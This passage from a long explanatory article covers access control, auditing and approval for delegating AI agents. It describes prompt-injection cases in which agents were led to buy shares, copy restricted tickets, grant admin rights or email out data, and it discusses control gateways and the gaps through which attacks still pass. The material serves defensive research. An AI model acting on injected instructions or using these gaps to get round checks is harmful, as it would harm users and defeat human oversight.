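The financial assistant, unlike the research assistant, had permission to buy shares, and it used that permission because of what it had read. In Unit 42's account, the financial assistant called the purchasing tool itself. That doesn't support Okta's description, which says the research assistant "inherited access" to the tool and suggests that a narrower token for the research assistant would have made the purchase fail. Narrowing the financial assistant's permissions would have helped, because the user had asked for a portfolio, a profile and some news, and the assistant didn't need permission to trade while it handled those requests.

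Unit 42 says it found no vulnerability in A2A itself, because any protocol that stores conversation history would allow the same attack. It hadn't seen the attack used outside its tests, and it considers the risk lower where one administrator controls all the agents. Its recommended fixes therefore concern how companies build and run agents. The main one is to have a person confirm sensitive actions through a channel that the model can't influence, such as a phone notification. Unit 42 also suggests showing users what their agents are doing, and ending a session when the other agent strays from the original request. That last check involves interpreting language, so a carefully worded message might pass it. Signed descriptions of each agent would prevent impersonation, but Unit 42 notes that they wouldn't stop a trusted agent that had been compromised.

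### Agents that recruit one another

In the second case, all the agents were part of one company's software. AppOmni, a security company that sells a monitoring product for agents, tested Now Assist, ServiceNow's AI platform. Many companies use ServiceNow's software to handle support tickets. A Now Assist agent that can't finish a task alone can find another agent to help. By default, agents that a company publishes to the same channel join the same team and can discover each other, often without administrators realizing it.

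Aaron Costello, a researcher at AppOmni, created a ServiceNow user who could open tickets but couldn't read anyone else's, and put a prompt injection in one of that user's tickets. An administrator then had an agent process the ticket. That agent could read and summarize tickets, and it recruited a second agent that could also change them. The second agent copied the contents of a restricted ticket into the low-privileged user's ticket, where the user could read them. In other tests, agents gave a user the administrator role or emailed data out. ServiceNow's protection against prompt injection was on throughout.

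Now Assist agents normally run with the permissions of whoever started the interaction. Here that user was an administrator, so limiting the agents to the user's permissions had little effect. The same problem arises when the office agent works for Omar.

ServiceNow told AppOmni that this behavior was intended, and clarified its documentation. Costello likewise told The Hacker News in November 2025 that it "isn't a bug in the AI". He recommended that customers use their settings to require a person to supervise any tool that changes records or sends mail, and leave disabled an option that overrides this supervision. He also recommended putting agents into separate teams by task, so that an agent that reads tickets can't recruit one that changes them.

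Strict attenuation would have stopped the copying. If the recruited agent had only the first agent's permissions, it could have read tickets but not changed them. However, this limit would also defeat the purpose of recruiting, which is to find an agent with abilities the first one lacks.

The solution is to treat authority and tools separately. If a user's request requires changing a ticket, a coordinating agent can hold the authority to have it changed without having a tool that changes tickets. It passes that authority to an agent that has the tool. If the user asked only for a summary, no such authority exists, so the coordinating agent cannot change anything, whichever agents it recruits.

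### Delegation as a set of relations

*Overlaying Governance*, by Ibrahim and Li (2026) of Huawei, describes a system in which authority starts with a person. The system keeps the limits on that authority in a central record that software checks before each action, instead of in tokens. It extends relationship-based access control, which derives permissions from recorded relationships. For example, Bob can view a document because he can view the folder that contains it.

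Two kinds of relationship are added for agents. A delegation links a person to an agent, or one agent to another. A scope, which here means a part of the organization such as a department or project, contains the sessions in which agents are working. For a resource o, let C(o) be the agents that a chain of delegations connects to a person who may view o, and S(o) the agents with an active session in a scope that covers o. The agents that may view o are

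C(o) ∩ S(o).

In one example, Bob may view an engineering folder and delegates to an agent for one hour. The agent can open the folder because it has both Bob's delegation and a session in the engineering scope. If the hour ends or someone removes the session, the agent loses access at its next request, and nobody has to track down a token. Removing one link in a chain of delegations also cuts off every agent that depended on it, although work that an outside service has already accepted may continue.

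Delegations can carry other conditions, such as a limit on how many times agents may pass the authority on. A limit of zero would let the coordinating agent work for Omar but not pass his authority to a helper.

Ibrahim and Li proved that their rules give an agent access only if some person has that access, a valid chain of delegations leads from that person to the agent, and the agent has a session in the right scope. They did not prove that each agent in the chain has less access than the one before, because they leave the rules for comparing scopes to whoever writes the policy. In their basic rules, a delegation names an agent but not a permission. If the company recorded only that Omar delegates to the coordinating agent and the coordinating agent to the helper, both agents could do everything Omar may do in that scope. To limit the helper to invoices, the company would have to add a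 condition or give the helper a narrower scope.

A second example shows how separate delegations help. Alice's planning agent uses one agent to read documents and another to change code. A design document contains an instruction to release the code. The reading agent can't act on the instruction because nobody delegated code access to that agent. But if the planning agent has already delegated code access to the coding agent, and the reading agent's summary repeats the instruction, a valid chain of delegations supports the release. The rules cover whose authority an agent has but not the planning agent's reason for using it.

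The extra checks were fast enough to be practical in tests on artificial data resembling Google Drive and Slack. With about 786,000 recorded relationships, the median check took just under 7 milliseconds. Some checks were much slower, and in the largest tests the agent rules made the average check take about 2.2 times as long. The rules work only if every action passes through software that consults the central record, so an agent with another route to a system can bypass them.

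### When the other agent belongs to someone else

A central record is practical only where one organization controls every agent. Reid and colleagues distinguish this setting from groups of organizations that have agreed on common rules, and from the open internet, where no central authority governs the agents. In each successive setting, more of the necessary controls are outside a company's reach. Surapani and colleagues found no documented system that handles delegation between organizations. In the arrangement they sketched, each side could verify only the agent it was directly dealing with.

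If the office agent asks a supplier's agent when a delivery will arrive, the company can't inspect that agent's permissions, limit which other agents it uses or stop those agents. The company can send the supplier's agent only an order number and give it no credentials for company systems. It can also remove the office agent's access to contracts and payments before the reply arrives, and treat the reply as cautiously as an email from a stranger.

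## Checking each action against the actions before it

If the company cuts off the office agent's access to contracts before a supplier's agent replies, the agent's permissions depend on what has already happened in the task. A person could occasionally make that change by hand, but an agent may make hundreds of tool calls a day. The company needs software that records each session (the agent's work on one task, from the user's request until the agent finishes) and checks that record before every action.

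The same record helps with the forbidden pairs that remain when the agent works for Omar. The agent can keep all eight permissions and lose the use of one only after it has used the other in a forbidden pair, instead of giving one up permanently.

### Deciding outside the model

The policy decision point checks a proposed action against the rules and determines whether to allow it. The policy enforcement point then lets the action through or blocks it. For agents, the enforcement point is often a gateway between the host and the tools that every tool call must pass through.

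*Bounded Agents* (Muruaga, 2026) notes that most deployments put their controls in the prompt instead, with instructions such as "always ask before deleting". The model reads that instruction along with the rest of its input and usually follows it. But if an injected instruction or a mistake leads the model to call the delete tool anyway, the host executes the call. A gateway that blocks unapproved deletions would stop the call regardless of what the model had read. To check whether a control actually restricts the agent, a reviewer can ask whether a forbidden call would still run if the model made it.

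### Why each request looks harmless

Conventional access control evaluates each request by itself, and Omar's permissions cover both reading a contract and mailing a supplier. The request to send mail may be identical whether or not the agent has opened the contract, so a gateway with no record of the session can't tell a routine reply from a leak. Siu and colleagues likewise include an agent's earlier steps in the context that determines whether an action is legitimate.

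A company still needs a record of the agent's earlier actions if it changes the agent's permissions during a task. Suppose the agent edits a ticket to justify a payment, and the company then replaces the agent's permission to edit tickets with permission to issue payments. The agent never holds both permissions at once, but it can still issue the payment that its own edit justified.

### The Agentic Principal Chain

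In August 2026, Muruaga, an independent researcher and the sole author of *Bounded Agents*, proposed a design that includes such a record, the Agentic Principal Chain (APC). At the start of a session, software outside the model creates a signed statement of what the agent may do. Its core is a scope with four parts:

S = (R, A, D, X)

- **R** lists the resources the agent may use.
- **A** lists the types of action it may take, such as reading, writing or sending something outside the company.
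- **D** lists the classes of data it may handle, such as public or confidential.
- **X** lists pairs of action types that must not both occur in one session.

Each pair in X is a composition rule, which forbids a combination of actions although each is permitted alone.

When one agent delegates to another, the software combines the first agent's scope with the scope of the second agent's role:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

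When one agent delegates to another, the first three parts can only shrink, which is ordinary attenuation, but the forbidden pairs accumulate. A helper must therefore obey the rules for its own role and all the rules that applied to the agent that started it, so no agent can escape a rule by delegating the work.

The software also tracks a budget with six limits, including limits on handoffs, irreversible actions and computing cost. Before each action, the decision point makes six checks and refuses the action if any check fails.

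| Check | Condition for allowing the action |
|---|---|
| Identity | The agent has a verified place in the chain that starts with the user |
| Scope, history and budget | The action is within the agent's scope and budget and completes no forbidden combination |
| Context | The request belongs to this task and this version of the rules |
| Approval | A high-impact action has a single-use approval for exactly that action |
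| Evidence | The log is available to record the action |
| Intent | The action fits the task that the user declared at the start |

For the second check, the gateway records the types of action already used in the session. When the agent proposes an action, the gateway checks whether it is forbidden in combination with any of them. The gateway also records the order of the actions, because some harmful outcomes take three or more steps without including a forbidden pair. To prevent these, a company can prohibit an ordered sequence of actions, such as reading a confidential file, writing its contents somewhere else and then sending that copy to a colleague.

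### Two sessions for Omar

Suppose the company enters its three forbidden pairs in X, and Omar starts two sessions. The agent has all eight permissions in both. In the first, he asks it to compare an invoice with the contract and note the result on a ticket. In the second, he asks it to deal with a supplier's complaint about a price.

| Session | Proposed action | Actions already in the history | Decision |
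|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Read invoice | None | Allowed |
| 1 | Read contract | Read invoice | Allowed |
| 1 | Edit ticket | Read invoice, read contract | Allowed |
| 2 | Read mail | None | Allowed |
| 2 | Read contract | Read mail | Allowed |
| 2 | Send mail to the supplier | Read mail, read contract | Refused |

The gateway blocks the last action whether the supplier's email contained an injected instruction or a legitimate question. It would also block a message that said only "we will reply on Monday", because it checks the type of action, not its text.

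The gateway checks pairs of actions regardless of their order. If the agent had mailed the supplier first, the gateway would have blocked it from opening the contract afterwards, even though a message already sent can't contain terms the agent hadn't yet read. A rule that accounted for order would allow this sequence.

APC allows one exception. If the task Omar declares at the start explicitly authorizes both actions in a pair, the software can drop the rule on that pair for the session. He could then have the agent read the contract and answer the supplier. But the rule would be absent in exactly the sessions where the agent does both, so the company would have to rely on the other checks to keep the contract's terms out of the mail. Rules on ordered sequences remain in force whatever the user declares.

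### What the two theorems guarantee

Muruaga proves two theorems about APC. The first, Blast Radius Monotonicity, limits the damage that a compromised agent can do after a handoff. The company gives each resource a score from 0 to 1 for the harm its misuse could cause, and each agent has a ceiling. The resources that the agent pᵢ can still reach are

BR(pᵢ) = R(pᵢ) ∩ {r : score(r) ≤ ceiling(pᵢ) − used(pᵢ)}.

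The theorem is that BR(pᵢ) ⊆ BR(pᵢ₋₁), so no agent can reach a resource that was out of reach for the agent before it.

Suppose Omar's coordinating agent has a ceiling of 1.0 and has used 0.40 to open a shared team document. It has 0.60 left, so it couldn't send an external email, which scores 0.78 in Muruaga's illustration. By default, a helper's ceiling is 70% of its parent's, and the helper inherits the amount its parent has already used. The helper therefore has 0.70 − 0.40 = 0.30 left. It could change a calendar entry, which scores 0.14, but couldn't open another shared document.

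The proof assumes that each handoff narrows the scope, that each agent inherits its parent's used budget, and that the scores stay the same along the chain. It covers one chain at a time. If the coordinating agent starts five helpers that don't share a running total, each has its own budget of 0.30, and together they could do more damage than any one of them could alone.

Under the second theorem, Composition Soundness, no series of allowed actions can produce an outcome the company prohibits if, for each such outcome, X contains a pair of action types that the outcome requires. To cause the outcome, an agent would have to take both actions in the pair. When it proposed the second, the first would already be in the history, so the gateway would refuse.

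This guarantee requires X to be complete and to stay the same throughout the session. The gateway also has to process actions one at a time. Otherwise, two helpers' actions could both pass the check before either entered the history. Each tool must also be assigned the correct action type, or the software will look for the wrong partners.

The theorem therefore shows that the gateway applies the company's list correctly, but not that the list is good. For each domain in the tests, Muruaga needed three to nine pairs and up to eight ordered sequences, so the lists can at least be short.

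### Tests that assume the model has failed

If a model ignores an injected instruction, the test doesn't show whether the gateway works, so Muruaga took the model's judgment out of the security tests.

The first test used InjecAgent, a public collection of 1,054 cases in which an attacker tries to make an agent call a harmful tool. Without running a model, the software assumed that the agent would attempt the attacker's call and checked whether APC would refuse it after the preceding action. Every attack therefore counted as successful without APC.

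| InjecAgent attacks | Cases | Succeeded with all rules | Succeeded with one rule missing |
|---|---|---|---|
| Data theft | 544 | 0% | 39.9% |
| Direct harm | 510 | 60.4% | 82.0% |

Data theft takes two steps, reading and sending, and the rules forbade that combination. Many direct-harm attacks need only one action that the agent is allowed to take, so there is no pair to forbid. The last column shows the risk of leaving a pair out of the rules. Muruaga had eight pairs for this benchmark, and removing one let about 217 of the 544 thefts through.

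On a second benchmark, Agent Security Bench (ASB), miscategorized tools let some attacks through. APC blocked all 200 attacks that ASB labels disruptive, but only 140 of the 200 it labels stealthy. The other 60 used two kinds of tool that sent data out, which the test's classifier had categorized as writing. Muruaga notes that the existing rules would have blocked both kinds if they had been categorized correctly.

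The third test used AgentDojo, a benchmark in which an agent carries out simulated office, banking, travel and Slack tasks. The agent ran on Claude Haiku 4.5. After the agent's first legitimate tool call, Muruaga's software inserted the attacker's call, as if the model had already followed the attacker's instructions. The test covered 609 combinations of a user's task and an attack.

| AgentDojo attacks | Succeeded without APC | Succeeded with APC |
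|---|---|---|
| Sending data or money out | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destruction, such as deleting files | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulation, such as adding calendar events | 90.5% | 12.1% |

The history check produced most of the reduction in the first row. The intent check, which compares an action with the declared task, produced the reductions in the other two rows.

Eighteen attacks still succeeded. Fourteen used the same type of action as the task, so an agent allowed to add one calendar event could add another. The other four involved reading followed by deleting, which Muruaga's rules didn't forbid.

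These tests are a good way to examine a gateway, but a real attacker could spread an attack over many steps and adapt to each refusal. Muruaga also tried 23 attacks designed with full knowledge of APC, and APC responded to all of them as expected from its design. This includes one that got through because the attacker put the reading and the sending in separate sessions, which APC doesn't connect. Nobody outside the project designed any of them, and there are no results yet from a working company.

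### The cost in finished tasks

Muruaga measured usefulness separately, with Claude Sonnet 4.6 as the agent's model and 949 combinations of a task and an attack. In the strict setting, APC refused every action that needed a person's approval. In the interactive setting, the software simulated that approval.

| Domain (combinations) | Tasks completed without APC | Strict | Interactive |
|---|---|---|---|
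| Office work (560) | 96.2% | 81.5% | 86.7% |
| Banking (144) | 68.8% | 50.0% | 58.8% |
| Travel (140) | 59.8% | 55.7% | 60.0% |
| Slack (105) | 73.0% | 56.5% | 60.0% |
| Overall change | | −13.9 points | −8.6 points |

The 8.6-point loss depends on someone always being there to approve. Muruaga also wrote separate categories and rules for each domain and corrected faulty ones before the final runs. A company could lose more if its staff make requests that nobody anticipated.

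Delay is a much smaller problem. On an idle laptop, 99% of the checks took no more than about 0.24 milliseconds, not counting network time.

### Older rules that depend on history

Muruaga presents composition rules over action types as a new building block that role-based access control, attribute-based access control and OAuth all lack, and knows of no current security system for agents that has them. But the idea of making access depend on earlier actions is much older.

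*The Chinese Wall Security Policy* (Brewer and Nash, 1989) formalized a rule for financial analysts who advise competing companies. A new analyst may open the files of Bank A, Oil Company A or Oil Company B. After she opens Oil Company A's files, the system must block her from Oil Company B's, but she can still open Bank A's. The system applies the rule by keeping a table of which files each analyst has opened.

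A second rule covers indirect leaks. If the analyst copied Oil Company A's data into Bank A's files, a colleague who advises Oil Company B could read it there. The system therefore stops anyone who has read one company's confidential data from writing to another company's files. *Brewer-Nash Scrutinised* (2024), a later formal check of the model, points out that this revokes write access implicitly, since the analyst loses a permission by reading something, without anyone withdrawing it. The office agent loses permission to send mail in much the same way when it opens a contract.

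The looser form of separation of duty also depends on history. *Separation of Duty in Role-Based Environments* (Simon and Zurko, 1997) reviewed the existing kinds and added one explicitly based on history. Jaeger and Tidswell (2001) group dynamic separation of duty with the Chinese Wall because both require a person's rights to change as they act.

Muruaga discusses both precedents and argues that Brewer and Nash's model restricts access to objects, while dynamic separation of duty restricts which roles a person can use together. On this account, neither restricts types of action across tool calls or covers a chain of delegation. The distinction is fair, although Brewer and Nash's second rule makes write access depend on earlier reads.

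A closer precedent, which Muruaga doesn't cite, is a 1998 system called Deeds. *History-based Access Control for Mobile Code* (Edjlali, Acharya and Chaudhary) describes how it controls Java programs downloaded from the web. One of its policies lets a program read local files only if it hasn't opened a network connection, and open a connection only if it hasn't read a local file. The policy therefore forbids a pair of action types. Deeds enforces it from outside the program, using a record of the program's past actions that needs only two yes-or-no values.

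The composition rule is therefore not new. APC adds a way to pass such rules along a chain of agents, together with budgets and a declared task.

### Progent: rules about the details of a call

An APC rule can't distinguish a payment to the right account from a payment to the wrong one. *Progent* (Shi, He and colleagues, 2025) addresses that gap with rules about the values in a call. For example, a rule might let the office agent issue a payment only if the amount is $1,200 and the account belongs to supplier 118. Progent blocks any call that no rule allows.

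Nobody can write such rules by hand for every task, so a language model drafts them from the user's request and proposes changes as the agent learns more. That model may read injected text as well. Progent therefore uses a solver, a program that can prove whether one set of conditions fits inside another. If A(P) is the set of calls that policy P allows, Progent applies a new policy P′ automatically only when

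A(P′) ⊆ A(P).

Any other change requires approval, unless the company has configured Progent to accept such changes automatically. Only 6% of the changes in the AgentDojo tests were of this kind. *Extending the Formalism and Theoretical Foundations of Cryptography to AI* (2026) warned in March that hostile tool results could lead Progent to relax its own restrictions. The solver, added in Progent's May 2026 revision, addresses that risk as long as whoever approves the changes judges them well.

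In tests with OpenAI's GPT-4o, 39.9% of the AgentDojo attacks succeeded without Progent and 1.0% with it. On ASB, Progent reduced the share from 70.3% to 3.9%. On both benchmarks, the agent completed about as many tasks with Progent as without it. In the AgentDojo run, every change that widened the agent's permissions was accepted, so the 1.0% doesn't include the protection that approval is meant to give. When a person reviewed the initial rules and each such change, no AgentDojo attack succeeded.

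Progent's rules can't refer to earlier calls. After the agent opens a contract, the drafting model might propose withdrawing the agent's permission to send mail, but it isn't required to. Shi and colleagues also exclude attacks that stay within the permissions a task needs, and harmful text that an agent writes without calling a tool.

Muruaga compared APC with an earlier version of Progent that used handwritten rules. No attack succeeded against either, and their completion rates differed by less than two percentage points. These results support using either system, but they don't show that a history check stops attacks that carefully written rules about single calls would miss. The two seem more useful together, since Progent can check a payment's amount and APC can check what the agent did before the payment.

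### CaMeL: following the data

Surapani and colleagues argue that a decision about a tool call should draw on a record of who passed authority to whom and a record of where the content behind the request came from. APC focuses on the first record, and CaMeL, a system from Google DeepMind, focuses on the second.

*CaMeLoT* (Nikolaou, Eckhoff and colleagues, 2026) describes how CaMeL divides the work between two models, following a pattern Willison proposed in 2023. One model reads only the user's request and writes the whole plan as a short program. The other extracts facts from emails and documents but can't call tools. An injected sentence can therefore change a value in the plan, such as an address, but can't add a step. An interpreter runs the plan and labels every value with its sources and the people who may read it. Before each tool call, it checks these labels against the company's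 rules.

Tracking where data came from is more precise than keeping a history of action types. Suppose Omar's agent reads a contract and then emails the supplier a delivery date from a ticket. APC would block the email because the agent had opened the contract. CaMeL could allow it, since nothing in it came from the contract, and still block an email that included the contract's terms.

The drawback is that the first model has to write the plan before it sees any of the data. *SecureClaw* (2026) reports tests of adapted versions of CaMeL and Progent on the same AgentDojo cases. None of 629 attacks succeeded against CaMeL, compared with 24 (3.8%) against Progent. But without an attack, CaMeL completed only 29 of 97 tasks, while Progent completed 59. *Agent-Sentry* (2026) reports a similar result on a broader benchmark, where CaMeL blocked 99.3% of attacks but retained only 31.0% of the agents'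 usefulness. It completed no tasks for three of the seven agents, because the planning model couldn't turn their tasks into a complete plan. Both research teams found the same weakness in CaMeL, though each was presenting a competing system and so had a reason to look for one.

CaMeL reduces task completion less for newer models. *Can CaMeLs Talk?* (Peters-Gill, Semler and colleagues, 2026) tested five models on professional tasks that a coordinating agent divides among four others. CaMeL reduced task completion by 21.6 percentage points on average, but by 13.4 points for the two strongest models, Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.5.

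They also found that CaMeL's protection doesn't carry over from one agent to the next. A coordinating agent can insert text from a database into its request to a second agent. The second agent's planning model then treats that text as a trusted instruction and may add a harmful step, even though each agent follows CaMeL's rules. Their extension, multi-CaMeL, sends instructions and data through separate channels and preserves the labels.

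| Protection | Average share of attacks that succeeded |
|---|---|
| No CaMeL | 12.9% |
| CaMeL on each agent separately | 0.2% |
| Multi-CaMeL | 0.0% |

These averages come from a version of AgentDojo with several agents. Two older models, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, account for most of the first average. Without CaMeL, attacks succeeded 1.5% of the time against Fable 5 and never against GPT-5.5, so this benchmark leaves little room to measure a defense's benefit on newer models. Peters-Gill and colleagues caution that stronger attacks have succeeded against every frontier model in large-scale tests. They also ran CaMeL without any rules about data, so the results support its fixed plan but not its labels. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports gaps in how CaMeL tracks information flow.

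CaMeL checks its rules one call at a time, but Nikolaou and colleagues point out that some rules concern the whole task. In their example, a security team's agent must resolve or escalate an incident ticket before it finishes. APC can't enforce this rule either, because it can forbid a second action but can't require one. CaMeLoT enforces such rules by examining every path through CaMeL's plan before any tool runs. If a path breaks a rule, the planning model receives that path and tries to repair the plan.

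Checking in advance also prevents half-finished work. With APC, the office agent might edit a ticket and then find that it can't issue the payment. But CaMeLoT needs a complete plan, so it can't check in advance when an agent chooses each step as it goes. It may also reject some safe plans, because it simplifies loops.

### How long the history should last

APC checks an action only against earlier actions in the same session. In Omar's first session, the agent read a contract and wrote on a ticket. If it wrote down the agreed price, another session could read the ticket and mail the price to a different supplier. Neither session would contain a forbidden pair, so APC would allow both.

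Brewer and Nash anticipated this problem and argued that the history must belong to the person, not to each program the person runs. Otherwise, an analyst could open one oil company's files with one program and its competitor's with another. Edjlali and colleagues also wanted histories that outlast a single program.

A permanent history would restrict the agent too much. If Omar's agent could never write to a supplier again after opening one contract, it would be useless for correspondence within a day. Sandhu criticized Brewer and Nash's model as too restrictive for practical use because it doesn't distinguish people from the programs that act for them. With that distinction, Omar could keep reading contracts and writing to suppliers himself while his agent's sessions had stricter limits.

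Systems that label data face a similar difficulty, known as label creep. When an agent combines sensitive and ordinary information, the result counts as sensitive, and so does everything made from it. In *The Limits of Information-Flow Control Enforcement for Agentic Systems*, Gregory, Domico and colleagues (2026) simulated how far these labels spread among agents, without using a language model. Labels spread more when information passed through intermediate agents, including a central coordinator. Concentrating the sensitive tools in a few agents reduced the spread. Using more agents also reduced it but created more connections to monitor. No arrangement prevented the spread entirely, so Gregory and colleagues conclude that systems also need a safe way to remove labels.

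Brewer and Nash's rules also let everyone read "sanitized" information, in which nobody can recognize the company it came from. The tool that returns only an agreed price is similar, because someone decided beforehand that Dana may have that one fact.

The company could attach the history to the data instead of keeping every session's history forever. When the agent writes on a ticket after reading a contract, the ticket system would mark the ticket as containing contract terms. Any later session that read the ticket would be unable to email outsiders, just as if it had opened the contract. Someone would need the authority to remove the mark from tickets that contain nothing confidential, or most of the company's tickets would eventually carry it.

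## Recording and approving actions so that someone answers for them

A gateway can use its history of actions to block a forbidden pair, but that history doesn't show who is responsible for the actions the gateway allowed. An auditor who finds a false payment a month later needs to know who asked for it, what led the agent to make it, and whether anyone approved it, but even an accurate log may not include this information.

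Suppose Omar asks the office agent to deal with a complaint from supplier 118. The agent reads the supplier's email, concludes that invoice 4471 is unpaid, and sends $1,200 to a bank account mentioned in the email. The account belongs to a thief. The contents of the payment log depend on whose identity the agent used.

| The agent acts with | Log entry | What an investigator can establish | What remains unknown |
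|---|---|---|---|
| A shared service account | "office-service paid $1,200" | A program with this account's credential made the payment | Which program it was, and who asked |
| Omar's login | "Omar paid $1,200" | The payment used Omar's login | Whether Omar or the agent made it |
| A token naming both | "Office agent, for Omar, paid $1,200" | The agent made the payment with authority from Omar | Whether Omar wanted this payment, and why the agent chose it |

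The token that names both is the most useful of the three, but Omar may have expected the agent to write a reply rather than issue a payment.

Surapani and colleagues use the term "attribution gap" for valid actions that nobody can trace to a task a human authorized. They consider such an action more dangerous than one without a valid login, because it passes every check and looks legitimate.

### How common the gap is

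In January 2026, the Cloud Security Alliance, a non-profit organization, surveyed 228 IT and security professionals. According to its press release, *More Than Two-Thirds of Organizations Cannot Clearly Distinguish AI Agent from Human* (2026), 68% of organizations cannot clearly distinguish AI agents from humans.

*Identity and Access Gaps in the Age of Autonomous AI* (Baron, 2026) supports the narrower claim that 32% of respondents could distinguish agents' actions from people's "very clearly". The remaining 68% may include organizations that can usually tell the two apart. While 69% agreed that they could trace an agent's actions to their context or to whoever started them, only 25% agreed strongly. The underlying problem is still real, since 43% reported that agents used shared service accounts and 31% that agents worked under a person's identity.

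Aembit, which sells software for managing agents' identities and access, commissioned the survey and helped write the questionnaire, but the Alliance's analysts interpreted the answers. The results are reasonable evidence that many organizations have trouble with attribution, but weak evidence of how many.

A separate Cloud Security Alliance (2026) survey, published with the identity company Strata, found that 28% could trace agents' actions to a human sponsor in all their environments. Surapani and colleagues infer that, if the survey is representative, about three-quarters of deployments lack accountability. This overstates the result, because an organization that can trace actions in all but one test environment also falls outside the 28%.

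### What a useful record holds

Surapani and colleagues and Muruaga propose similar contents for the record of each action. For Omar's case, the company might keep the following.

| Field | Entry |
|---|---|
| Requester | Omar |
| Each delegate | Office agent, then a helper that searched the invoices |
| Task | Deal with supplier 118's complaint |
| Permission used | Issue payments |
| Policy version | Payment rules, version 12 |
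| Material that prompted the action | Supplier's email of March 3, invoice 4471 |
| Decision | Allowed, no approval required |
| Result | $1,200 sent to an account ending in 302 |

An investigator could now open the email and see that its account number differs from the one in the invoice system. The policy version matters because the company may have changed its rules since the payment. Version 12 let the agent pay a new account without asking anyone, so the company would have to correct that rule as well as recover the money.

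The gateway should record refusals too. Without them, Surapani and colleagues point out, nobody can distinguish correct refusals from incorrect ones.

The material that prompted an action is the hardest field to fill in. The agent may have read 40 documents before making a payment, and the record can show what it read but not which sentence influenced it. Asking the agent for its reasons only produces more text from the same model. Surapani and colleagues describe PCAS, a research system that records, as each step runs, which earlier results it depended on. Such records grow quickly, so a company might keep them in full only for high-risk actions.

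An investigator also has to be able to combine the records. The mail, invoice and payment systems each keep their own log, and their clocks may not match. If every entry for a task carries the same task number, the investigator can collect them with one search. PROV-DM, a World Wide Web Consortium standard for describing this kind of history, includes a relation called "actedOnBehalfOf" that can link the helper to the office agent and the office agent to Omar. Even with a common format, the mail entries will be missing if the mail system deletes its logs after 30 days and the supplier complains after 60.

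A complete log is a risk because it can contain personal data, contract terms and details of tokens. The thieves in the Drift breach searched customer records for this kind of secret. The company can store a reference to the email instead of its text, and leave credentials out. It should also include permission to read the log in its review, since an agent with that permission might learn contract terms without opening a contract.

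### Making tampering visible

An intruder who takes over an agent may try to erase the evidence. Muruaga's design makes this harder by chaining the entries with a hash function, which turns any text into a short code that changes if the text changes. If eᵢ is the i-th entry, its code is

hᵢ = H(eᵢ, hᵢ₋₁).

Each entry's code therefore depends on the previous entry's code. If someone edits the third entry in a log, its code no longer matches the one used to calculate the fourth entry's code, so anyone who repeats the calculation will find the mismatch. Removing the third entry also causes a mismatch.

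Removing the fourth and fifth entries goes undetected, because the first three still match one another and nothing in them indicates that more should follow. Muruaga proposes keeping the latest code somewhere independent, for example by publishing it at intervals, or using storage that only allows additions. If the company sends the latest code to an outside party every hour, an intruder can remove at most the last hour's entries unnoticed. The outside copy also exposes an intruder who edits the third entry and recalculates every code after it.

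A hash chain protects a log's contents, whether or not they are useful. For example, it would preserve the entry "office-service paid $1,200", which doesn't show who requested the payment.

The agent shouldn't be able to write or delete these records itself. TechInformed reports that the joint guidance from five countries' cyber agencies recommends holding any request to delete logs until a person reviews it. In the guidance's scenario, that would have stopped the update agent from clearing the firewall logs.

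Muruaga's rules also require the gateway to block an action if it can't reach the log. A log failure therefore stops the agent, which is reasonable for payments but perhaps not for reading a public web page.

The gateway writes its entry before the action runs, so it shows that the gateway allowed a payment but not whether the payment went through. The company needs a second entry for the result. If that entry is missing, someone has to check the payment system before the agent tries again, or the company may pay the supplier twice.

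### Choosing what a person must approve

Signatures can make a record more convincing, but Surapani and colleagues note that a signature can show only that the holder of a key authorized something, not that the person understood and intended a particular result. If Omar signs a request to "deal with the complaint", his signature doesn't show that he meant to approve a payment. Surapani and colleagues argue that more cryptography can't solve this problem, but that involving a person in consequential actions is one way to do so.

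The five-country guidance recommends human approval for actions that have a high impact or are hard to reverse, such as resetting a system or deleting critical records. Muruaga turns a similar idea into a score:

impact = w₁ × irreversibility + w₂ × reach + w₃ × sensitivity.

Each rating runs from 0 to 1. The company chooses the weights and a threshold above which a person must approve an action. With invented weights of 0.4, 0.3 and 0.3 and a threshold of 0.5, the office agent's actions might score as follows.

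| Action | Irreversibility | Reach | Sensitivity | Impact | Needs approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Issue a payment | 0.9 | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.69 | Yes |
| Edit a ticket | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.3 | 0.19 | No |
| Permanently delete a ticket | 1.0 | 0.1 | 0.2 | 0.49 | No |

The last row shows a weakness of weighted scores. Nobody can undo the deletion, but its low ratings for reach and sensitivity keep it below the threshold. A company could avoid this by requiring approval for every irreversible action, whatever its score. It also needs a limit on the total an agent can pay, because an agent could make many small payments that each score too low to need approval.

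The approver must have the authority to make the decision. *Provable Authority*, a 2026 proposal for verifying who may authorize a transaction, states that approval cannot make up for missing authority. If the agent asks Dana to approve the payment, her approval shouldn't count, because she can't issue payments herself. Omar's approval would count, but only for that payment. The agent's standing permissions would stay the same, and the gateway would check the next payment against the same limits.

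### Approving the exact action

An approval is useful as evidence only if it covers what the agent then does. In *Approve What, Exactly?*, Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill (2026) take this principle from European payment rules. Under those rules, a payer making a remote payment must see the amount and the payee. The code the payer uses must be linked to both, and changing either makes the code invalid.

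The company can apply the same rule to its agent:

1. The agent proposes a payment, and the gateway stores the amount, the bank account and the invoice number.
2. The gateway calculates a hash of these details and sends the details to Omar's phone.
3. Omar checks them, and his phone signs the hash.
4. The gateway makes the stored payment once and discards the approval.

If the agent changes $1,200 to $12,000, the hash changes and the approval no longer applies. The gateway has to use the stored details to write the message Omar sees on his phone. If the agent wrote the message, Omar would be approving a description that might not match the payment.

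General consent is a poor substitute for approval of a specific action. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* describes an automatic reviewer that checks a coding agent's actions against what the user asked for. When the reviewer wrongly allowed a dangerous action, it had usually identified the danger but wrongly treated something the user said as consent. A user who asks an agent to "clean up the PR" (a proposed code change) hasn't agreed to let the agent overwrite the project's history. People who read a log can make the same mistake.

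Kodathala and colleagues, who propose a design of their own, examined ten current runtimes, the software that runs agents. By their reading, none produces an approval record that an outsider can verify. An outsider who sees an entry reading "approved by Omar" can trust it only as far as they trust the company's own software.

### When people approve without looking

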